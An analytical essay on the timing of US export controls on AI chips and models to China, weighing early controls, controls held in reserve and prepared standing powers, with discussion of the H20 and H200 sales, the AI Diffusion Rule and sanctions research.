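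Anthropic calls for action against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and gaps in the equipment controls. It also wants to stop Chinese developers from copying American models through "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. BIS has since restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

A control that slows a rival's rate of AI progress achieves more the earlier it starts, because the gap between the two countries keeps growing. Suppose two countries start level, and AI capability doubles every six months in one and every eight months in the other. The slower country will need eight extra months to match what the faster one has after two years, and 16 extra months to match what it has after four. The gap would not grow if AI sped up research equally in both countries, since a country that was a year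 behind would stay a year behind.

Copying reduces the lead again. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close through distillation, smuggled chips and foreign data centres. After three and a half years of chip controls, the American lead was still perhaps only several months, so it showed little sign of compounding. Anthropic blames the loopholes and expects compounding to strengthen as AI does more of the research.

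Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls, because it sells access to its models and Chinese developers offer cheaper ones. In the scenario it hopes for, Chinese firms compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Amodei denies that controls are a way to "duck the competition". The company's interest is a good reason to check its dates and its claims about distillation against other sources, though it does not refute its reasoning.

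In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes Anthropic's forecast of when such AI will arrive. He argues that the date has slipped from 2026–2027 to 2028, and says he has heard since 2017 that the technology is two years away. His first point is weak, because Anthropic expects the technology to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier dates.

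Ding's argument about how quickly AI will spread is more serious. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and he expects AI to spread slowly too. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, an early lead is worth less, and China has longer to build a chip industry that American controls cannot reach.

The CSIS figures suggest that a long wait could also make controls more effective. CSIS believes that China can already assemble enough chips to match a 100,000-GPU training run but will struggle once a single model requires millions. This supports early controls only if Chinese factories have not caught up by then.

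### Whether uncertainty favours acting now

Rasser and Wolf conclude that it is "too tenuous and risky" to rely on identifying the right time to act in the future. But if officials cannot forecast the best time to impose a control, they also cannot know that October 2022 was the best time. The same argument would have supported a ban in 2018, and it would support an immediate ban on almost any new technology.

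The worked example shows why uncertainty alone does not justify acting early. Suppose a late control is equally likely to avert 20 per cent of the harm or all of it. Waiting then costs either 18 or 2, an average of 10, which is the same as acting now. Average cost therefore favours neither choice, though a government that especially fears the worst outcome might still act now.

The case for acting early requires reason to think that later controls will probably work less well. Hidden progress, stockpiling and the spread of tools without American parts are such reasons. Growing demand for chips suggests the opposite. On this reading, the case for acting in 2022 depends on whether Chinese supply would have grown faster than demand for chips.

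Supporters of the 2022 controls can still reply that officials did not need to identify the ideal moment. Officials had good evidence that China depended on foreign chips and machines, but they could not be sure this would last. They could later relax a rule imposed too early, as BIS did for the H200 in January 2026, but they could not recall chips already exported. A government that is unsure of the timing should therefore risk acting too early rather than too late.

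I find this the most persuasive argument for early controls, but it assumes that a government can correct the mistake of acting too early.

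## The case for holding controls in reserve

Supporters of early controls expect that a government can relax a rule it imposed too soon. People who would hold controls in reserve reply that relaxing the rule does not make the buyer dependent again. Once Chinese companies have found other suppliers, cutting them off from American chips does much less damage.

### Keeping commercial buyers dependent

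Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made this case three months after the October 2022 rule. In CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023), he argued mainly that the power to deny China advanced chips was becoming more valuable every year, and that the Biden administration had wasted it by using it at once. He wanted to keep China dependent so that the United States could cut it off "when necessary".

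*To Stay Ahead of China in AI* (Scharre, 2023) argued that a ban would speed up China's drive for independence. China imported more than $400 billion of chips a year, so foreign manufacturers had a strong incentive to remove American technology from their products and keep selling there. Chinese data centres would switch to domestic suppliers because they were more reliable, giving those suppliers more customers and revenue. As chips improved, the fixed performance limit would also cover more of the market each year. Sullivan wanted this, but Scharre saw it as a narrow control becoming a broad one without anyone deciding to broaden it.

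Scharre would allow sales to Chinese commercial companies but block those for military use or human rights abuses. His model is the 2020 action against Huawei, in which the United States cut the company off from advanced 5G chips and crippled its 5G business abroad. That worked because Huawei still depended on chips made with American technology.

The weak point of Scharre's policy is that it depends on separating commercial buyers from military ones. Sullivan thought that distinction could not be enforced, and an internet company that buys chips lawfully can rent them to a military laboratory over a network. Scharre thinks American officials are wrong to assume that every civilian advance in China helps its armed forces. Even if he is right, his policy requires a way to tell which advances do.

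Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, would restrict exports by product instead of by buyer. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), he argued for letting Chinese companies buy finished chips while tightening the controls on chipmaking equipment. Chinese developers would then have little reason to use inferior domestic chips, and Chinese factories would struggle to improve them. Thompson also worried that if China cannot buy advanced chips, most of which are made in Taiwan, it has less to lose by attacking the island.

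His version is easier to enforce than Scharre's, because an inspector can tell a lithography machine from a GPU but cannot easily tell what a GPU is calculating. It also puts no limit on how much computing power China can buy.

### How buyers insure themselves

Economists have formalised the idea that using leverage destroys it. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant country, the "hegemon", that supplies something other countries need. Foreign governments first choose their industrial and trade policies. The hegemon then demands concessions from foreign firms and threatens to cut off those that refuse. A firm complies only if complying costs less than losing access.

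The hegemon's power is therefore the gap between what a firm is worth with the hegemon's supplies and what it is worth without them. The hegemon can widen this gap by making its supplies more attractive or by making the alternatives worse. Thompson proposes doing both, by offering China good chips and withholding the machines it needs to make its own.

Foreign governments anticipate the threats and try to reduce their dependence on the hegemon by subsidising domestic substitutes or restricting imports from it. In the simplest version of the model, which concerns international payment systems, every country cuts its ties with the hegemon completely. All of them would have been better off with neither the coercion nor the defences. If the hegemon can make a binding commitment to limit its demands, other countries have less reason to leave, and it ends up with more power than it would have had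 without the commitment.

Clayton and colleagues also find that power falls off steeply as a supplier loses its monopoly. A standard formula shows how steeply. Suppose a supplier accounts for a share s of what a buyer spends on some input, and the buyer combines suppliers in the way economists usually assume. Losing that supplier multiplies the cost of the input by

(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1)),

where ε measures how easily the buyer can substitute one supplier for another. With ε = 3, losing a supplier with 95 per cent of the spending makes the input 4.5 times as expensive. At 85 per cent the multiple is 2.6, and at 50 per cent it is 1.4. China would thus not have to replace American chips entirely to escape most of the pressure. A domestic industry that supplied 15 per cent of the market could already make a large difference, provided that it could expand at similar cost.

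The theory supports Scharre on how to preserve leverage, but it does not show whether that leverage is worth preserving. In the payment-system model, a foreign firm that prospers by using the hegemon's services does the hegemon no harm, but the danger in exporting AI chips is what the buyer does with them.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Clayton and colleagues suggest that a hegemon can bind itself through international organisations, whose rules limit its later use of threats. No such organisation decides when the United States may stop selling chips. BIS can legally rewrite its rules within days, which makes its promises unreliable. Congress could require proof of military use before any ban, but a later Congress could repeal the requirement.

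Nvidia's H20 chip complied with the October 2023 limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration barred its sale to China anyway. *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China* (Tam and Tam, 2025) reported that week that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had flown to Beijing. Three months later the administration reversed its decision. A Chinese company choosing between writing its software for Nvidia's chips or Huawei's had to allow for another ban.

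A deeper problem is that Scharre wants to keep the power to cut China off for the time when AI matters most, which is when China would most want a guaranteed supply. A promise to keep supplying China would not reassure Beijing if it made an exception for that time, and making it without the exception would mean giving up the power Scharre wants to keep.

Announcing the strategy can also make it fail. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* later reported that senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that regulators responded by discouraging companies from buying the H20.

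### When an unused threat works

Research on economic sanctions gives some support to holding controls in reserve. In their survey *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott judged about a third of sanctions episodes since the First World War at least partly successful. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that studies of imposed sanctions underrate coercion, because threats that succeed before sanctions begin leave little trace. A government that expects to give in eventually does better to give in before the sanctions start, so countries tend to end up imposing sanctions on the most stubborn targets.

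Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is less encouraging about China. He found that countries concede less when they expect more conflict with the country threatening them, because a concession now weakens them in the next dispute. Allies often give in to threats of mild sanctions, while rivals resist even costly ones. Chinese leaders have good reason to expect more disputes with Washington.

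Whether a threat is believed also depends on the record of the country making it. Timothy Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013) found that targets were more likely to give in to an American threat if the United States had recently punished another country for resisting, and less likely if it had recently backed down. This complicates holding controls in reserve, because using them occasionally keeps the threat believable, but each use gives buyers another reason to prepare for a cut-off. The UnPopulist's essay *A Trade War Will Exacerbate the Chinese Threat* argues that a cut-off "only works once", because the Communist Party now knows what to expect.

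Threats can also span industries. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), a dominant country gets its power by combining threats, such as blocking semiconductors and access to the dollar at once. China can do the same with its manufacturing. Its restrictions on rare earths, for which buyers have few substitutes, show why a cut-off that the United States holds in reserve may hurt its own economy far more by the time it is needed than seemed likely at first.

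All this research concerns threats meant to change what a target does. With AI, a government might demand that China stop training a dangerous model or admit inspectors, and China would have to believe that its chip supply would continue if it complied. But a government may also hold a control in reserve to deny China chips later, without demanding anything. That works whatever China believes or concedes, as long as China still needs the chips when the control takes effect and does not already have enough.

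### The H20 and H200 sales

The Trump administration's chip sales are the closest the United States has come to this policy since 2022. In the summer of 2025, the administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip in China, and Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China* reports that Beijing warned state-linked firms against using Nvidia's products. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025. That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025).

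In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, and that AMD could sell a comparable one, in return for a 25 per cent fee. According to JD Supra, the rule that followed in January covers chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles.

Sellers must certify that American customers have enough supply and that the Chinese buyer has safeguards against misuse by remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule also caps sales of each chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export,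 and that BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments from other countries. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to go through the United States to reach China, and the US government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff. That route appears to avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which had raised doubts about the H20 deal.

The official reasons were mostly commercial. Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That is compatible with Scharre's aim of keeping China dependent, but neither Trump nor Kessler described the sales as leverage to use later.

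A reserve policy also needs officials who are free to refuse a sale. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Beijing turned out to restrict H200 sales more than Washington did. On the day in January that BIS released the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that White House adviser David Sacks believed China was "rejecting" the chip. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

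China began admitting some H200s in August under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under the rules BIS enforces, these chips had already been exported to China.

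On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200's generation of chips to China and planned no further shipments. It gave no reason, and its forecast for the current quarter includes no such sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts these sales at $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. Nvidia cannot have booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales in that quarter, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

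As of December 2026, Chinese companies want more American chips than their government will let them have. Scharre expected commercial buyers to stay dependent on American chips if the United States kept selling to them. Many apparently would have, but his argument did not account for Beijing overruling them.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The American controls on encryption show how long a restriction can outlast its usefulness. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. In practice, companies could easily export mass-market products only if the products' encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which meant about a trillion possible keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

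By then strong encryption was already spreading. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by Netscape's 40-bit encryption in eight days, using his colleagues' computers when they were idle. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

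The Clinton administration loosened the rules in stages and in January 2000 let companies export most retail products with keys of any length, almost nine years after PGP's release. Some browsers and websites still supported the old, weak "export-grade" keys in 2015, when researchers discovered FREAK, an attack that forced them to fall back on those keys.

Intelligence agencies did benefit from the delay, since most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. But the agencies had a strong interest in keeping the rules, while the harm fell on software companies and on foreign users who had no say. A chip control could persist for similar reasons after China learned to make the chips. This weakens the argument that officials can safely act early because they can relax a rule later.

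The comparison fits model weights better than hardware, because anyone could copy PGP for free, while a country that wants more chips needs factories. BIS has also changed course faster in recent years. For example, it lifted the restrictions on chip-design software after about six weeks.

### Leverage that lapses unused

Holding a cut-off in reserve works only if China still depends on American suppliers when the cut-off is imposed. Suppose that a cut-off would do 40 per cent more damage each year, because AI needs increasing amounts of computing power, and that each year there is some chance of China ending its dependence. Waiting another year increases the expected damage only if that chance is below about 29 per cent (1 − 1/1.4). Scharre and his critics could accept this calculation and still disagree about the chance, which depends partly on whether American sales lower it.

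China was seeking independence from foreign chips well before the October 2022 rule. But the UnPopulist essay points out that good foreign chips had reduced demand for the domestic ones that Chinese industrial policy promoted. If so, continued sales might have slowed China's progress toward independence without changing its aims.

The H200 sales do not settle the case for holding controls in reserve, because they came after three years of controls and the H20 reversals. Beijing might have accepted dependence on American chips more readily if the United States had never imposed the 2022 rule. But that is little help to a government deciding now, because Washington cannot return to its position of September 2022, and the H200 episode suggests that resuming sales does not by itself restore the leverage.

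### What it costs to keep a buyer dependent

Every chip sold to keep China dependent also trains or runs Chinese AI models. CSIS estimates that the H200s waiting in Hong Kong could supply six training runs as large as the biggest American ones if Beijing released the chips. China would keep those chips even if the US later cut off sales.

The downside of selling chips to preserve dependence also grows over time. Chinese companies will depend on an American chip only if it is clearly better than what they can buy at home, so the United States has to offer stronger chips as Chinese ones improve. The move from the H20 to the H200 fits this pattern, whatever its motive. To preserve dependence, the United States may end up exporting the chips that an early control would have kept back.

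Renting out computing power would suit a policy of holding controls in reserve better than selling chips, because the American company can watch for some kinds of misuse and switch off the service in a crisis, although it cannot take back a model the customer has already trained. The United States has moved the other way with its November 2026 rule on remote access.

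## The case for preparing powers now and deciding later

Advocates of preparation want a government to know more before it commits either to a restriction, by acting early, or to continued sales, by holding back.

The fullest case for preparing powers now and deciding later is *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. The essay is about AI regulation in general and mentions export controls only in an endnote, so applying its argument to exports requires some interpretation.

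### The argument for building capacity

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm they might cause or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
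4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

The case depends most on the fourth assumption. If a government could hire experts, set up secure testing and write sound rules within weeks, it could safely wait without preparing. Winter and Bullock say this work takes years but do not measure how long any particular agency needed. For export controls the claim is only partly right, because BIS can bring a rule into force within days, although it cannot find out that quickly which models are dangerous or where the chips are.

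They reject early restrictions because governments predict technology badly and rules are hard to change. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. But they also think an unprepared government will probably regulate harshly and incompetently when it finally sees the danger.

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to preparation, even to measures with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. The only drawback that worries them is slower innovation. Option theory doesn't justify going that far, since the worked example put a limit on what readiness is worth.

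The essay does not address another drawback of preparing first, which is that chip sales continue in the meantime and BIS cannot recall chips that have already shipped. Preparation is therefore a better substitute for early control for exports that are easy to stop, such as access to a model over a network, than for shipments of hardware.

### What the measures would mean for exports

Winter and Bullock want developers of the most advanced models to report to a federal agency on their safety test results and precautions against theft. BIS proposed a rule of this kind in September 2024. Winter and Bullock estimate that the burden would amount to about five companies each sending an email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details, but no AI company objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order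 behind it.

Such reports would show BIS which models were approaching a dangerous capability before anyone exported them. Matthew Eitel wrote at the time, in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the reports would give officials the data to decide which models to restrict. The equivalent for hardware would be a record of which data centres hold advanced chips.

Government testing would help BIS define a controlled model by what it can do. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give a permanent legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. Without these tests, BIS has to rely on substitutes such as how much computation was used in training, and developers can design around a numerical threshold, as Nvidia did with the A800 chip.

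Security matters even more for export controls than for domestic regulation. A licensing requirement binds only the developer, so controlling exports of model weights achieves little if a foreign intelligence service can steal them. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary federal security standards, which agencies could make a condition of grants and contracts.

They consider hiring the most important measure. BIS would need engineers who can foresee how a chip designer will get around a threshold, but AI companies can pay them many times a government salary. One proposal is a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts for emergencies. This is risky in export control because many of those experts would work for companies that stand to gain or lose from the decision.

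The last measure is to let agencies, not legislatures, define which models a rule covers. Winter and Bullock's example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. They think DeepSeek's cheap training run for V3 made that threshold more or less obsolete within months. Changing it would have required a new law.

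BIS can already rewrite its export control thresholds without Congress, but an updated threshold can still measure the wrong thing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that thresholds based on training computation would become outdated as developers found other ways to improve their models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. Officials will notice such a shift in time only if they have good information about how developers work.

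### Open model weights and the decision to wait

The US government took much the same position in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, had to advise on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered three options: restricting such models, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

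It chose monitoring because, in its view, the evidence neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be appropriate. A ban would also have prevented some of the research needed to settle the question.

In the monitoring that NTIA's *Recommendations* describes, officials would choose early-warning indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and list possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, they would consider acting, but nothing would happen automatically. NTIA admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

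Nobody can withdraw a published weight file, so the warning has to come before release. NTIA proposed watching closed models, which have usually gained new capabilities first. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

Suppose the runway is nine months. If officials need three months to test a new closed model, two to agree on a response and one to bring a rule into force, they have three months to spare. If the runway shrinks to five months, the rule takes effect a month after the open weights are released. Preparation can shorten the government's six months, but it cannot stop open developers from catching up faster. If an open-weight model gains the capability first, there is no runway.

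The lead time also does little against a Chinese developer that BIS cannot stop from publishing a model. Eitel noted in 2024 that China's AI industry was betting heavily on open models, and NTIA accepted that restrictions would depend significantly on agreement between countries.

The law also has a gap, because American export rules generally exempt published technology. A developer can therefore take a model outside the rules by releasing its weights. To use the option that NTIA wanted to preserve, the government would have to restrict publication of the weights. Eitel expected restrictions on models to revive constitutional arguments about free speech protections, which can cover source code in the United States.

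The government built little of the promised capacity. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report, and the proposed reporting rule lapsed with it. CAISI continued to test models, but Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that bills to create a federal testing system had no serious chance of passing and that the government was struggling to fill critical AI posts. The government has followed NTIA's advice to prepare much less closely than its advice not to restrict open weights.

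### Standing powers over emerging technologies

By 2018 Congress had prepared one such power. Section 4817 of ECRA provides for controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security. Officials must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread to other countries. As other countries catch up, the first and third factors make a control harder to justify, so the power weakens the longer officials wait to use it.

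For years the United States made little use of section 4817 for AI. Cremean finds that it was slow to put AI on the control list in the six years after ECRA, although it had identified AI as a high-risk emerging technology. BIS also did not use section 4817 for the equipment controls of October 2022. The Commerce Department relied on the section in June 2026, when it controlled two AI models by letter.

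BIS can also put an item in 0Y521, the holding category on its control list. In January 2020 it added software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. This control was narrow and covered a specialised product, which Cremean says is true of AI software controls generally. A broader control would need a technical definition of a dangerous general-purpose model, which is not part of the legal power.

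### Rules that wait for a trigger

Another way to prepare is to write the rule now and state what will trigger it. Winter and Bullock call such rules "if-then commitments". The trigger might be a test result, an amount of computation, a serious incident or a date. When Bullock (2026) restated the argument in July, a reader replied that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. Choosing a trigger in advance settles at least part of that problem.

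The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights came close to this design. It covered only models trained with computation above a threshold, and BIS believed that no existing model met its criteria, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The control would therefore apply only once a developer trained a large enough model. Exporting that model's weights would then require a licence for every destination, although an exception covered many transfers to companies from close allies.

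ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold would also rise as developers released bigger open-weight models, because the rule did not cover a closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one. This spared American companies from needing a licence for a model inferior to one anyone could download. But the rule judged models by computation alone. If a Chinese developer matched the best American models with a tenth of the computation and published the result, the threshold would not move, even though the control would protect much less.

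A date is a simpler trigger. BIS (2025) suspended its Affiliates Rule for one year from 10 November 2025 and provided for it to return automatically when the year ended. The rule extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. A date is predictable, but it is not tied to how dangerous the exports have become.

An automatic trigger stops officials from hesitating, but it can also impose a control needlessly, for example when a large training run produces a harmless model. NTIA's version avoids this by leaving the final decision to officials, though that makes it less certain that they will act, particularly if a trade negotiation is under way when the indicator crosses its threshold.

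### The AI Diffusion Rule

The control on weights was a small part of a detailed worldwide system for licensing chips, set out in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Companies from close allies could obtain a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one non-allied country. American companies with the same authorisation had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

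Authorised companies would also have had to report their chips at each facility to BIS twice a year, store controlled weights on dedicated devices, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection that gave access to those weights. Much of this is what Winter and Bullock mean by capacity. BIS would have known where many of the world's AI chips were, and could have tightened or loosened a quota without designing a new system.

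But the rule immediately burdened countries that posed little threat. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" when it stopped enforcement in May 2025.

Replacing the old rule proved difficult. BIS sent a new rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally removed most of the old rule in November 2026, 18 months after ending enforcement, but kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Morrison Foerster describes confusion during those 18 months about which parts of the old rule were still valid.

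The dormant control on weights disappeared too. A government that wants such a control to survive would do better to keep it separate from restrictions that immediately cost companies money. Even keeping it in the regulations may not be enough. The entry for model weights was still there in June 2026, yet the Commerce Department controlled two models through a letter to one company instead of using the entry.

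### Whether prepared powers invite use

Winter and Bullock answer several objections to their proposal, including that a government equipped to intervene will look for reasons to do so. They reply that reporting duties, testing and hiring don't give the government power to prohibit anything, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. Bullock adds that AI companies may prefer a government that can regulate competently if the public suddenly demands action.

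The reply is weaker for export controls, because the better information would go directly to BIS, which can already impose restrictions. Eitel saw the reporting rule as a step towards controls on models. Yet BIS has not been cautious when it lacked information. It justified the broad controls of 2022 partly by saying that it could no longer tell where products would end up in China. This supports Winter and Bullock's view that a better-informed government can be less heavy-handed.

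Delegation is a more serious problem, because the public and its representatives have less say if an agency can redefine its own rules. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and democratic control often conflict. They would limit the powers Congress delegates and rely on Congress and the White House to oversee how agencies use them.

The end of the AI Diffusion Rule shows how weak that oversight can be. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement that the Diffusion Rule would not be enforced was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The department had argued that the announcement was only a first step towards rescinding the Diffusion Rule. GAO issued its decision a year after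 the announcement, long after companies had stopped following the Diffusion Rule.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, such as an expanded Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence. They cite a contract dispute in which, they say, the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its negotiating position. Although the same powers could be valuable in a real emergency, they prefer measures that protect citizens without making it much easier to threaten them, such as safety testing. They also suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

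Export law already gives BIS something close to an emergency power in the is-informed letter, and BIS would keep that power even if the plan included no new ones. Preparation could reduce the danger of political misuse, because BIS would find it harder to single out a company once it had published criteria for every developer.

### Stockpiling before the trigger

Winter and Bullock do not consider how foreign buyers would react to a government openly preparing to act. Buyers can learn from a published trigger what to buy, and may also get a good idea of how long they have to do it.

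Chinese companies have responded to such warnings before. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that they stepped up efforts to stockpile chips when they realised the United States would limit their access, and have continued to do so whenever they expected new restrictions. In late 2024, discussion of a possible control on the H20 was already a reason to expect more stockpiling.

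These companies clearly bought extra chips, but the number is uncertain. Gupta and colleagues do not estimate it. CSIS's estimate of the A800s and H800s bought before the October 2023 ban gives only an upper limit for those models, because companies would have bought many of them anyway.

In the worked example, even moderate stockpiling could cancel the whole benefit of readiness, by reducing the share of harm that a late control averts from 80 to 60 per cent.

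Delayed start dates and suspensions give buyers notice, as triggers do. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed four months before most of its requirements applied, and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule gave the companies covered by that rule a year. BIS could shorten the notice by making a control binding as soon as the trigger occurs, though it would then have to deal with goods already in transit. It could also limit purchases beforehand with a cap like the one in the H200 rule.

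The remote-access rule of November 2026 deals with stockpiling in another way. It applies when a data centre outside China begins providing significant computing power to Chinese companies after its chips have arrived. A supplier therefore cannot safely fill a data centre for permitted customers and switch to Chinese ones later. The rule does little about chips inside China, where BIS has trouble carrying out inspections.

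BIS could instead choose a trigger that buyers cannot predict, such as the result of a confidential test. But then Congress and the companies could not easily check whether the trigger had been met, which would worsen the problem of democratic control.

A developer that expects a control on its next model could publish the weights first, much as a buyer might stockpile goods. Under rules like those of 2025, that would put the model permanently beyond control. Announcing a trigger in advance is least likely to undermine controls on network access, because customers cannot stockpile next year's access.

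## Whether powerful AI will arrive before China can replace American chips

Much of the disagreement about timing depends on when AI will become powerful enough to shift the balance of power between countries, and when China will be able to do without American chips. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 policy brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes two scenarios. In the first, transformative AI arrives within two or three years, while China still lacks advanced chips. China can then run far fewer AI systems than the United States, even if its developers have matched or copied the best models. In the second, transformative AI takes ten years or more. China uses the time to build its own chip industry, and the controls mainly reduce Nvidia's revenue and speed up its Chinese competitors.

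Chip analyst Dylan Patel, whom ICLE quotes, expects the restrictions to help China in the long run unless AI "does something in the short-term". Amodei's case for early controls assumes the short scenario, while Thompson's objection to chip controls is stronger in the long one. Counting from early 2025, the short scenario ends in early 2028 and the long one begins in 2035, so neither covers the seven years in between.

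### When an early control backfires

The outcome also depends on when China would have replaced American chips if the United States had kept selling them. In an invented example, controls imposed in 2022 begin to affect Chinese AI systems in 2024. China replaces American chips in 2034, but would have done so in 2038 without the controls. "Decisive AI" here means AI that gives a large advantage to whichever country can run the most of it.

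| When decisive AI arrives | What the early controls have done |
|---|---|
| Before 2024 | Nothing yet, because Chinese developers still have enough chips |
| 2024 to 2034 | Left China short of chips when it most needs them |
| 2034 to 2038 | Made China independent when it would otherwise still have needed American chips |
| After 2038 | Cost American companies sales, with no effect on China's supply at that time |

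The controls backfire only if decisive AI arrives between 2034 and 2038. The length of that window equals the number of years by which the controls sped up China's independence from American chips. If they sped it up by only one year, the window would last one year, and even someone who expects AI to develop slowly would have little reason to fear that the controls will backfire. The case against early controls therefore requires both a long wait for powerful AI and evidence that the controls bring Chinese independence much closer.

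A government that held its controls in reserve could also cut China off between 2024 and 2034. The disadvantages of waiting are that China would benefit from the chips it had bought in the meantime and that a cut-off takes time to work.

### How fast AI is improving

Test results from 2026 favour the short scenario. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well AI systems work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. Eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

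Progress on longer tasks has been more regular. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months, which is about an eightfold increase each year. If models could do a day's work now and this trend continued, in two years they would be able to do tasks that involve more than three months' work.

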